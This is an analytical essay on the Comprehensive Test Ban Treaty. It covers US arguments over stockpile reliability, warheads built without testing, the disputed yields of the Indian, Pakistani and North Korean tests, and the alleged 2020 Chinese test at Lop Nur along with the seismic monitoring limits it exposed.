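Opponents of the treaty argued that it would make American weapons less reliable. Spring (1999) made this case in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, a week before the vote. He noted that the Energy Department had aimed for warheads that worked at least 99 percent of the time. By 1987 about a third of the weapon types that had entered the stockpile had needed nuclear tests after deployment because of a problem, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had revealed it. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, had already responded to these figures in 1987, arguing that most of the serious failures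 involved warheads that the laboratories had not tested properly in the first place, many of them from around the time of the 1958 moratorium.

Six former defence secretaries warned that after thirty years without tests, the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a weapon, and would go through "an extended unlearning curve". Several senators and former officials, including Henry Kissinger, thought the stewardship programme was too immature to judge. This was a fair objection at the time, since many of the programme's machines did not yet exist.

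Spring also objected that the ban would reduce the United States' flexibility. American laboratories had usually designed each warhead for a particular missile, so he expected that without new warheads the country could not replace its missiles and would eventually disarm. He added that Russia and China could meanwhile cheat with small tests. Some opponents claimed that a country could hide a 70-kiloton explosion in an underground cavity. The physicist David Hafemeister answered that the cavity would have to be about 200 metres wide and a kilometre deep, and that nobody had ever built one.

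The complaints continued after the vote. The National Institute for Public Policy (2011) argued that ratification would bind the United States without bringing the treaty into force, and would not stop countries from building primitive weapons, which had never needed testing. In October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended a return to testing, saying that a country should make sure its weapons work properly (Losey 2025, *Experts*, Defense News).

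Supporters reply by citing the annual assessments. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on each type of warhead, and the secretaries of defence and energy tell the president whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. Officials had completed 12 such assessments by early 2008 without asking for a nuclear test. In 2025 Brandon Williams, who heads the agency that runs the American weapons programme, told Congress that the deployed stockpile remained safe and effective, and said he would not advise testing.

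The National Academy of Sciences' 2012 study supported this judgment, provided that the government kept funding stewardship and retained enough skilled people. The study settled much of the doubt raised in 1999 because the Academy's committee could examine more than a decade of results.

Nobody can confirm these judgments by exploding a warhead, and the laboratories are assessing their own work. But reassurance does not serve all their interests, since a director who wanted to resume testing had a chance to ask for it every year. The record since 1999 is good evidence that the United States can keep its tested designs working, though it is not proof that an inspector would discover every rare fault.

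Spring's prediction of disarmament has proved wrong. The United States moved an existing warhead from one land-based missile to another, and it plans to put versions of that warhead on its next land-based missile. He was more accurate about safety improvements. The two main types of warhead on American submarine missiles still lack the insensitive high explosive that makes an accidental detonation much less likely, and replacing their explosive would have meant changing the part of the weapon that designers can no longer test.

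### Warheads fielded or planned since the last tests

The treaty's effect on new weapons is harder to judge, because governments use the word "new" loosely. A "new" warhead may have a different case or a lower yield but the same nuclear components, it may combine components tested in different weapons or slightly adjust a tested design, or it may work in a way its makers have never tested. The third kind is the one that mattered to the treaty's supporters. The public record contains many weapons of the first two kinds but no confirmed example of the third.

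| Warhead | Relation to tested designs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Reliable Replacement Warhead | Adapted from a tested design that never entered service | Cancelled in 2009 |
| American W76-2 | Lower-yield version of an existing warhead | In service |
| American W93 | Based on tested designs, according to officials | In development for the mid-2030s |
| French TNA and TNO | Based on the robust design tried in the last French tests | In service |
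| British replacement warhead | Details secret | In development for the 2030s |
| Russian "new types" | Unknown | Claimed by officials, with no public proof |
| Warheads on newer Chinese missiles | Probably from the tests of the 1990s | In service |

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the most ambitious American project. Cold War designers had sought as much yield as possible from small, light warheads, which left little margin for error. In the 2000s the Bush administration proposed a heavier warhead with wider margins and better safety features, and argued that it would make a return to testing less likely. The laboratories said they could certify it without an explosion. According to Spring, however, the director of Los Alamos had earlier said that he would not certify a new design of the general type in the stockpile without a test.

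In 2007 the administration chose Livermore's proposal, partly because it stayed close to a design that the laboratory had tested. Congress then withheld the money. Many members saw no clear need for the weapon, and a recent study had found that plutonium cores would last much longer than expected. The Obama administration ended the project in 2009, so the laboratories never had to show whether the armed forces would trust the weapon.

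The W76-2 involved far less risk. The Trump administration asked for a low-yield submarine warhead in 2018, and the navy had it at sea by the end of 2019. Unofficial estimates put its yield at 5 to 7 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the ordinary W76. Analysts believe engineers did this by disabling the secondary, so that only the fission primary explodes. If so, the new military option it gave the president required almost no new physics.

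The W93 is a larger project. It will also go on submarine missiles, and the United States plans to produce the first one in the mid-2030s. Officials say that its nuclear design will draw on deployed and previously tested designs and will not need an explosive test. Until the laboratories publish more, outsiders can't tell how much the W93 will differ from those designs.

France has gone furthest in putting redesigned warheads into service. The TNA, carried by an air-launched cruise missile, replaced a tested warhead around 2010. According to Mian, French officials called it the first warhead in the world whose safety and reliability they had demonstrated through simulation and laboratory experiments. The TNO, for submarine missiles, followed in about 2016, and an updated version entered service in 2025. France built these new models without new explosions, but its designers used the robust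 concept from the 1995 and 1996 test series, which had been chosen and tested for exactly this purpose.

In 2013 a British government review estimated that designing, certifying and producing a new thermonuclear warhead for a ballistic missile would take 17 years. This assumed that designers began with a fairly well-understood concept and that the United States helped with the non-nuclear parts. A warhead for a cruise missile might take 24 years. According to the review, a faster programme was possible, but only at high risk. In 2020 the government announced that it would replace its current warhead, and it is now developing the replacement alongside the American W93.

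The Russian claims are the hardest to assess. Mian quotes Rady Ilkaev, scientific director of one of Russia's two weapons laboratories, who listed creating new types of warhead among the laboratory's main tasks. Russia has also fielded or tested several unusual delivery systems, including a gliding vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target. But a new delivery system can carry an old type of warhead, and Russia has not published evidence that would let outsiders tell whether these systems carry new ones.

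China has put new missiles into service since 1996 and expanded its stockpile to roughly 600 warheads by 2025. Its designers had much less test data than their American or Russian counterparts, and the expansion seems to rely mainly on warhead designs they finished before the ban. The treaty does not prevent China from building more warheads to those designs.

### Garwin's prediction and Mian's objection

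Garwin acknowledged in 1997 that the treaty allowed countries to develop weapons, but predicted that they would mostly only maintain and rebuild the types their armed forces already trusted. Mian looked at the same countries almost twenty years later and concluded that the treaty's entry into force might not significantly constrain any of them.

Much of Mian's evidence concerns intentions, and a plan is weaker evidence than a warhead in service. In 2015, for example, Congress created a programme to keep American designers practised in every step from a first concept to a deployable weapon. Congress asked them to build prototypes, pass on their skills to younger staff and shorten the time a new design takes. The programme apparently had no money when Mian wrote, and although Congress later provided some, it has not led to a fielded warhead. British and Russian plans also show that officials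 expected to keep designing weapons.

The Academy's 2012 study helps explain the disagreement. Its committee thought the established powers were unlikely to deploy new strategic weapons "outside the design range of their nuclear-explosion test experience" without several multi-kiloton tests, which other countries would probably detect. It saw much more room for weapons with modest capabilities. On this view, design continues, as Mian says, but cannot go very far from what designers have already tested, as Garwin says. The weapons known to have entered service since 1996 fit the Academy's judgment. Garwin's broader prediction was too strong, because France and the United States have done more than maintain their existing models.

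The ban may only partly explain the absence of more radical designs. By 1996 the established powers already had compact hydrogen bombs, and the end of the Cold War had reduced the demand for more. The United States had about 30 types of warhead in 1985 and expected to have nine by 2000, a decline that owed much to retirements and disarmament. Congress, not the treaty, stopped the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and it also refused to fund a nuclear weapon to destroy deeply buried bunkers.

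Some demand for new weapons remained. In 2014 John Foster, a former director of Livermore, called for prototypes of three weapons: one with a very low yield, one that could destroy an enemy's communications with an electromagnetic pulse, and one that could penetrate deep underground. A simple modification produced the W76-2, which met part of the first request. Weapons built specially for the other two purposes might have needed designs further from the tested range, and the United States has announced neither. This is consistent with the ban acting as a constraint, but also with the armed forces having little interest.

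The constraint also affects countries unevenly. A country that has run a thousand tests has more proven designs to adapt than one that has run 45. This is one reason the experts Losey interviewed in 2025 opposed a return to American testing. Other countries would test too, and they would have more to learn.

How much the ban restrains designers may also change with time. With better computers, a government might trust designs that differ more from those it has tested, as Mian's argument implies, but losing experienced people could make it more cautious. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test was 64 in 2026, and nearly everyone who will work on the W93 has learned the job without seeing a calculation checked against a nuclear test.

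## India, Pakistan and North Korea

The established nuclear powers could accept a test ban partly because they already had the results of earlier tests. When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, India had carried out one explosion, and Pakistan and North Korea none. None of the three signed, and all tested afterwards. India and Pakistan both tested within three weeks in May 1998 and then stopped. North Korea tested six times in eleven years. Their records give some idea of what a country loses by stopping early.

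### India's objection to the treaty

India exploded its first nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 18 May 1974 and described the test as peaceful. *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?* (Sublette, 2001) reports that the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the yield at 10 to 15 kilotons that day. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods they would sell only under international inspection, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India did not test again for 24 years.

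Indian governments had called for a test ban since Nehru's appeal of 1954, and in 1993 and 1994 their diplomats supported a zero-yield treaty. Their position hardened after May 1995, when other governments made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent without obtaining a timetable for disarmament. India now wanted the test ban to commit the nuclear powers to such a timetable and to prohibit subcritical experiments and other laboratory work on weapons. Its diplomats argued that a treaty without this prohibition could drive testing into laboratories, as the 1963 treaty had driven it underground.

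Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator, announced on 20 June 1996 that India would not accept the draft treaty. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records her complaint that the nuclear powers' "technological preferences" had shaped the text more than the needs of disarmament had. In August she raised the technical objection that the established powers could use computer simulation and data from their past explosions to develop a new generation of weapons without testing. In his *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) to parliament, Foreign Minister Gujral accused these powers of wanting to keep their "nuclear hegemony".

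The United States answered that India wanted to keep its own options open. Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, called India insincere (RFE/RL, 1996). John Holum, who directed the American arms control agency, argued that maintaining old designs was very different from developing new ones with confidence. He also warned that tying a test ban to complete disarmament would result in neither.

Ghose was largely right about the treaty's effect, since the established powers did keep designing warheads. But her remedy would have been very hard to enforce, because inspectors would have needed constant access to weapons laboratories. She was also open about India's interest in its own weapons, saying in the same June speech that neighbouring states were continuing their programmes and that India could not accept restraints on its capability while others kept their arsenals. The objection on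 principle and the wish to keep the option of a bomb were both reasons to refuse the treaty, so the refusal does not show which mattered more.

The last dispute was about how the treaty would enter into force. On 28 June, eight days after Ghose's announcement, a new draft required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan had pressed for such a rule because they did not want to be bound while India remained free to test. India proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough, as in the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, complained that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). He said the same day that India had observed a voluntary moratorium since 1974 and had no plans to change that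 policy. After the General Assembly voted in September, he repeated that India would not sign and said that nearly every non-aligned speaker had raised the same objections (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996).

### The explosions of May 1998

A new Indian government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 and tested nuclear weapons within two months. India announced three explosions at Pokhran on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who headed India's atomic energy programme, said that the largest Indian device was a two-stage hydrogen bomb with a yield of 43 kilotons. Physics Today (1998) reported him as saying that its designers had kept the yield low to avoid damaging a village five kilometres away. A second device was a lighter, more compact version of India's 1974 design.

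Seismologists abroad thought both countries had exaggerated. Terry Wallace of the University of Arizona compared their claims with records from 22 stations, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reported his results:

| Tests | Announced yield (kilotons) | Wallace's estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | 56, of which 43 from the thermonuclear device | 10–15 |
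| India, 13 May | 0.8 | No explosion detected |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 40–45 | 9–12 |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 15–18 | 4–6 |

A separate study in *Science* reached similar conclusions and counted three Indian explosions instead of five, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998).

Indian scientists replied in detail. Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, pointed out that seismologists can compare two explosions at the same site more reliably than they can measure either one alone. They used the relation

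difference in magnitude = C × log(Y₁/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two yields and C is between 0.75 and 0.8. Eight stations had recorded both the 1974 explosion and those of 11 May 1998. After a correction, the later signal was about 0.5 units larger, which makes the explosions about 4.45 times as powerful. If the 1974 yield was 12 to 13 kilotons, the yield on 11 May was 53 to 58.

The correction allowed for the layout of the test. The two large devices went off together in shafts a kilometre apart on an east–west line, so their waves reached most distant stations slightly out of step and partly cancelled. Wallace had found no such pattern. Even without the correction, the average difference at the eight stations was about 0.43 units, which gives more than 40 kilotons.

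The official yield for 1974 matters much more, because the Indian calculation depends on it. If the explosions of 11 May released only 10 to 15 kilotons, the same comparison implies that the 1974 device yielded only about 2 to 4 kilotons. Outsiders doubted the official 1974 figure too. Sublette notes that India and Pakistan have consistently announced higher yields than the evidence available to outsiders supports, beginning with the 1974 explosion.

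Sikka and colleagues objected that foreign seismologists had underestimated the yield by treating Pokhran's geology like that of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Americans had earlier made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet tests. Sikka's team also calculated 58 kilotons from surface waves, which depend less on local geology. The same formula would give about 32 to 95 kilotons for the four American surface-wave readings. Even the lowest of these is well above Wallace's estimate, so the surface waves give the official account some support.

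Seismic estimates could not show what kind of device had exploded. Wallace thought a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons was too small for a full test of a hydrogen bomb. But Ray Kidder, a former Livermore weapons designer, said a thermonuclear device could have produced a signal as small as India's. Sikka and colleagues made a similar point, citing an American thermonuclear device that yielded only 2.3 kilotons.

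### Santhanam's challenge

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the test site preparations for India's defence research organisation, sided with the critics, saying that the thermonuclear device had yielded much less than the government claimed. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) quotes his conclusion that India should therefore not rush to sign the test ban treaty.

Santhanam gave his evidence the following month in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009), written with Ashok Parthasarathi, a former science adviser to the prime minister. They argued that the thermonuclear device's second stage had failed. Santhanam's organisation had placed seismic instruments in the shafts and up to 2.5 kilometres away. The atomic scientists accepted its reading for the fission bomb but rejected its reading for the thermonuclear device, and blamed the geology. Santhanam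 thought this implausible because the two shafts were so close together. He also noted that the thermonuclear device's shaft and the winch frame above it had survived intact, and that the explosion had left no real crater.

The two organisations had already argued about this in late 1998, at a meeting called by the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra. When neither side gave way, Mishra asked those present to vote, although several were military chiefs with no expertise in measuring yields. He then announced that the government would stand by Chidambaram.

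In 2009 the government again rejected Santhanam's claim. Chidambaram said that critics had a duty to produce scientific evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *India's NSA*, and the national security adviser said that India did not need to test again. Chidambaram's evidence included radioactive sodium and manganese in rock samples from the site, which he attributed to fusion. Santhanam replied that traces of the same isotopes had been found in an Indian reactor where no fusion took place, so only the amounts could settle the question. India has not published the amounts, which other physicists could use to judge the result but also to learn something about the design.

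Santhanam's account also has problems. He put the fission bomb at 25 kilotons, twice the official figure and more than Wallace's estimate for all three devices together. He therefore agreed with the foreign critics that the hydrogen bomb had underperformed, but not about the size of the explosions. He also said that the fission bomb left a crater 25 metres across and that a 50-kiloton explosion should have left one of almost 70 metres. But at comparable depths, doubling the yield usually widens a crater by only about a quarter, and a deeply buried explosion may leave no crater at all. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since Chidambaram was defending his own programme and Santhanam wanted India to remain free to test.

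His remark about the 1974 explosion may have weakened the official case more. He said the scientists who analysed the samples had told him that the announced yield was substantially higher than the one they had reported. If so, Sikka and colleagues relied on a comparison that started from an inflated yield.

### What outsiders know of India's arsenal

India stopped testing after 1998, so outsiders still disagree about its most powerful weapons. Repeating the thermonuclear test could have removed most of the doubt. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the 1998 tests demonstrated yields of up to 12 kilotons. The Bulletin thinks India may since have introduced boosted warheads of perhaps 40 kilotons, but finds no public evidence of two-stage ones. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists likewise considered the fission design proven but India's progress on boosted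 and thermonuclear designs highly uncertain, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026).

Santhanam claimed that eleven years after the test, India had deployed the 25-kiloton fission bomb on several kinds of delivery system but had not turned the thermonuclear device into a weapon. He thought it absurd to put a 25-kiloton warhead on a 3,500-kilometre-range missile and said that deterrence needed 150 to 350 kilotons. Indian governments have disagreed, at least in public. They describe their policy as minimum deterrence, and a Hiroshima-class fission bomb can destroy the centre of a city.

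The halt has not kept India's arsenal small. The federation estimates that India has about 190 warheads. DT Next's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* explains that plutonium limits this number. By the start of 2026, India had produced roughly 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 170, which is enough for 140 to 225 warheads at four kilograms each. The amount each warhead needs depends on its design, so uncertainty about how sophisticated the designs are also makes the arsenal harder to count.

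### Pakistan's untested bomb and later warheads

Pakistan had a usable weapon before it tested one. Its scientists began designing a uranium implosion bomb in 1983 and ran extended trials without fissile material. They started work on a deliverable version in 1988, and in 1995 the air force concluded that an F-16 fighter could drop it. Mian, who takes these dates from a semi-official history, suggests that Pakistan might never have tested if India had not done so first. South Africa and Israel had already relied on untested weapons, though South Africa used the simpler gun design.

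The same history describes the five devices of 28 May as boosted, four of them as low-yield weapons, and the device of 30 May as meant for missiles and aircraft. Seismologists could not confirm any of this. They recorded one explosion on each day, with about a quarter of the announced yield.

Since then Pakistan has developed ground- and air-launched cruise missiles and a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres. Kristensen and Norris (2015) report in *New Nuclear Notebook* that Pakistan's foreign secretary acknowledged "low-yield, tactical" nuclear weapons in October 2015. The cruise missiles are much slimmer than Pakistan's ballistic missiles, so they need a more compact warhead, perhaps one that uses plutonium.

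Nobody outside Pakistan knows how these warheads relate to the devices of 1998. Mian finds it hard to believe that they are the same, because the missiles did not exist then. He infers that Pakistan is confident that it can significantly modify tested designs. That is plausible, but engineers may instead have built the missiles around devices they had already tested, or the warheads may be less reliable than Pakistani officials imply. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the air-launched Ra'ad missile was in service by July 2025. They estimate the arsenal at about 170 warheads, up from 110 to 130 in 2015.

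Pakistan also had foreign help. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and 2004, it handed over drawings it had bought from the network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's uranium programme. The drawings showed an implosion bomb that China had tested in 1966. American officials concluded that China had given Pakistan the design in the early 1980s. So although Pakistan had not tested its bomb of 1995, China may have already tested the design.

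### North Korea's six tests

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and began testing in 2006. Yield estimates from foreign governments and seismologists vary widely, so the table gives approximate ranges.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | North Korean description |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 | A successful test |
| 25 May 2009 | 2–7 | More powerful than the first |
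| 12 February 2013 | 6–16 | A smaller, lighter device |
| 6 January 2016 | 6–16 | A hydrogen bomb |
| 9 September 2016 | 10–25 | A standardised missile warhead |
| 3 September 2017 | Mostly 100–250 | A hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile |

North Korea's first test probably went wrong. The country had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons, and the explosion released a small fraction of that. A country that never tested might have put the same design into service without discovering the fault, and untested implosion weapons in general carry this risk.

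North Korea's next tests produced explosions in the range of the Hiroshima bomb. In January 2016 it said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but foreign experts thought the explosion was too small for one. India had been in much the same position in 1998. North Korea tested twice more in the following twenty months, and by most estimates the last explosion was at least five times as powerful as any of its earlier ones.

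That explosion is good evidence of a thermonuclear weapon, but not proof. In 1952 the United States obtained 500 kilotons from a bomb that used fission alone, though the bomb was heavy and needed a great deal of uranium. Analysts cannot tell from seismic records whether the North Korean device was small enough for a missile or would survive the return through the atmosphere. State media published photographs of a compact two-part device shortly before the explosion, but nobody outside the country can confirm that it was the one tested. In April 2018 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a halt to testing and said his country no longer needed it.

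North Korea has also kept adding warheads. The EurAsian Times (2026), citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that it has 60, including ten added in 2025.

### Stopping after a few tests

The timing of the tests may matter as much as the number. India and Pakistan each carried out their 1998 tests within three days, so designers could not analyse one result, change the weapon and try again. North Korea left between eight months and almost four years between tests, so its engineers could correct a fault and then test the correction. Even if every official claim about the 1998 tests is accurate, India has tested a two-stage weapon only once, at a yield well below what it would want from a strategic warhead.

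India's record since then suggests that a halt at this stage can hold a country back. It has had 28 years, a large scientific establishment and steadily better computers, yet independent analysts still do not credit it with a deployed hydrogen bomb. North Korea, though much poorer, reached yields on the order of a hydrogen bomb's within eleven years of its first test. China needed only six tests to reach a hydrogen bomb in the 1960s. This fits the National Academy of Sciences' judgment that an inexperienced country would need repeated tests to master such weapons.

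However, other differences between the three countries could explain much of the contrast. North Korea was working in the 2010s and could draw on decades more published physics than China had. It dealt with Khan's network, and outsiders do not know whether it also obtained weapon designs or test data from abroad. India may be able to build larger weapons but see little military need for them. Secrecy also affects the comparison, because if India had perfected a hydrogen bomb in the laboratory without testing it, outsiders might have no evidence of it.

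The case that stopping tests limits weapons is therefore strongest for thermonuclear weapons and much weaker for smaller changes. Pakistan has conducted no known nuclear test since 1998, yet it has probably adapted its warheads to several new missiles since then. Stopping tests early seems to have limited how powerful a warhead India and Pakistan could trust, but it did not limit how many warheads they could build or how many kinds of missile could carry them.

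### The price of testing

Testing in a single burst made political sense even if it was poor engineering. When American satellites detected preparations at Pokhran in late 1995, diplomatic pressure helped persuade India not to go ahead. In 1998 India exploded five devices in three days, finishing the series before similar pressure could build. The threat of penalties did not prevent the tests, but it probably reduced what Indian designers could learn from them.

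American law required sanctions on both India and Pakistan. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and opposed loans from international lenders. The UN Security Council condemned the tests in June 1998 and called on both countries to stop, but imposed no sanctions. Pakistan suffered more because it depended heavily on foreign loans. It froze foreign-currency bank accounts on the day of its first test. Congress soon exempted food exports and allowed the president to waive other measures. President George W. Bush lifted most of what remained in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

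North Korea has faced much harsher consequences. The Security Council responded to each of its six tests with a resolution, and sanctions that began with arms and luxury goods eventually covered most of its exports and restricted its oil supplies. The sanctions did not stop the programme. Robichaud notes that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but may deter others from starting. Enforcement has also weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

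The prospect of nuclear trade later gave India another reason to keep its moratorium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had long refused most nuclear trade with countries that would not accept inspection of all their facilities. In 2005 India promised the United States that it would continue its moratorium and open its civilian reactors to inspectors. On 5 September 2008 its foreign minister repeated the promise on testing, and the next day the group exempted India from the rule. India could now import uranium and reactors while keeping its weapons. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

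The waiver did not legally oblige India to stop testing, and Indian ministers insisted that the moratorium remained voluntary. But under the American law that permitted the trade, the exemption ends if India tests, and several members of the group said they would expect the same. Santhanam was therefore arguing for India's freedom to test only a year after India had gained a strong commercial reason not to.

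Pakistan received no such exemption. It links its restraint to India's, and repeated at a June 2016 meeting that it would not be the first in its region to resume testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither country has tested since 1998. Their restraint also depends on what larger powers do, because suppliers would struggle to punish India for testing if the United States, Russia or China had already resumed testing.

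## The alleged Chinese test of 2020 and the strain on the ban

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno, 2026). He said the Chinese army had hidden its tests by decoupling, a method that muffles an explosion, because it knew the tests broke China's commitments.

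American officials had hinted at Chinese nuclear testing for years. In August 2019 the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that any violated the 1996 treaty. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's speech the first direct American accusation of a Chinese violation.

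### A small signal in Kazakhstan

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some of the evidence on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site in western China, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*) and said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later, in a speech to diplomats in Geneva, he more cautiously called it "a probable explosion" (Newsday).

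The seismic signal from the 2020 event was tiny. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, even the weakest of those tests shook the ground roughly 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, had said on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test at the time in question.

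Floyd's second statement greatly weakened this defence. On 17 February Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which it can recognise a nuclear explosion, so nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only after eleven days. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a network can record a signal without identifying its cause, but the first left the impression that the instruments had recorded nothing.

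### Explosion or earthquake

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal and compared its compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces mainly compressional waves. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves. The compressional waves in this signal were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

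The location is uncertain for the same reason. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but the coordinates Floyd published are well over 100 kilometres from it, as Osugi points out, and put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. With so little data, the errors in these positions could be large, so the coordinates don't establish whether the signal came from the test site.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, takes a firmer view. It places the source beneath the test site and argues that the two signals match neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It suggests that the first came from an explosion in an underground chamber and the second from the chamber collapsing, which would explain the twelve seconds between them. But two small earthquakes, or two blasts at a mine, can also occur seconds apart. An explosion and a collapse would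 have to happen in the same place, and the published coordinates provide no evidence that the two signals came from the same place.

Small events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, over an area roughly 750 kilometres across. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, although the organisation's reviewed catalogue listed only one for that day. The listed event came 80 minutes after the disputed signal, and he thought it too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and most were in places already known for seismic activity, so he suspected mining and other industry. He identified none of them as a nuclear test. No analyst has reviewed his automatically generated list, and he did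 not study the 9:18 signal separately. Still, weak and unexplained signals are common enough in this part of China that one alone is poor evidence of a test.

Satellite images have not settled whether the test took place. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They would have missed a test elsewhere on the large site, or one that left no marks on the surface. Other images show new tunnels, roads, power lines and explosives stores at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. Analysts have seen similar construction at the American and Russian test sites, so it shows that China is investing in the site but not what it does there.

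The American government may have better evidence than it has published. Yeaw would not say whether it had any besides the seismic readings. UNITED24 Media cites a Washington Post report of 9 March that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish institute, finds it significant that no member of Congress with access to the secret reports has disputed them. It also notes that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. China could have done more to clear itself. Like Russia, it turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site. The State Department has also complained that China blocks the monitoring organisation's access to data from seismic stations in China.

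The public evidence makes an explosion plausible and a nuclear explosion possible. Yeaw's near-certainty would require evidence that the United States has not released.

### The 500-ton level

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) says that the organisation's network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. That is roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and half the yield the negotiators designed the system to detect. 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities are operating, and it recorded all six North Korean tests.

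The figure describes what the network can recognise as a possible nuclear test, but its instruments register much smaller disturbances. A station's software compares the strength of ground motion over a short interval with that over a longer one, and records a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations combine recordings from an array of seismometers, which reduces random noise by a factor of up to the square root of the number of instruments. An array of 16 can therefore detect signals up to four times weaker than a single seismometer could, though the gain is smaller in practice. Analysts need signals from several stations to work out where and when an event took place. For this part of Asia, Kitov estimates that the catalogue starts to miss real events below about magnitude 4.

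Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at former test sites, where archives hold recordings of past explosions. Kitov's method compares the shape of an incoming signal with the recording of an earlier event nearby, and it can find signals about ten times weaker than the standard method can. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of the Livermore laboratory, wrote in 2020 that such comparisons might reveal new underground explosions of a few tons or less. The 500-ton level is therefore a cautious figure for the whole world, and a state that tested at a well-known site would risk detection at lower yields too. Proof that the explosion was nuclear would be less likely. Radioactive particles or gases would be direct evidence, and nobody has announced finding any from June 2020.

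The treaty's negotiators expected disputes about small events and provided other ways to resolve them. A government can demand an explanation from another, directly or through the organisation. It can also ask for an inspection, in which an international team searches the area around the event for traces of a nuclear explosion. Governments can give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tons so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. The member states, not the organisation, judge what happened. None of these procedures is available until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. Even if it entered into force now, inspectors would be looking for traces more than six years old.

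### Decoupling

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant instruments. In a decoupled test, it explodes inside a large underground chamber, and much less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons programme, compares this to a stealth aircraft that looks smaller on radar than it is. Decoupling makes verification harder because a seismologist who measures a small signal cannot tell whether it came from a small explosion or a muffled larger one.

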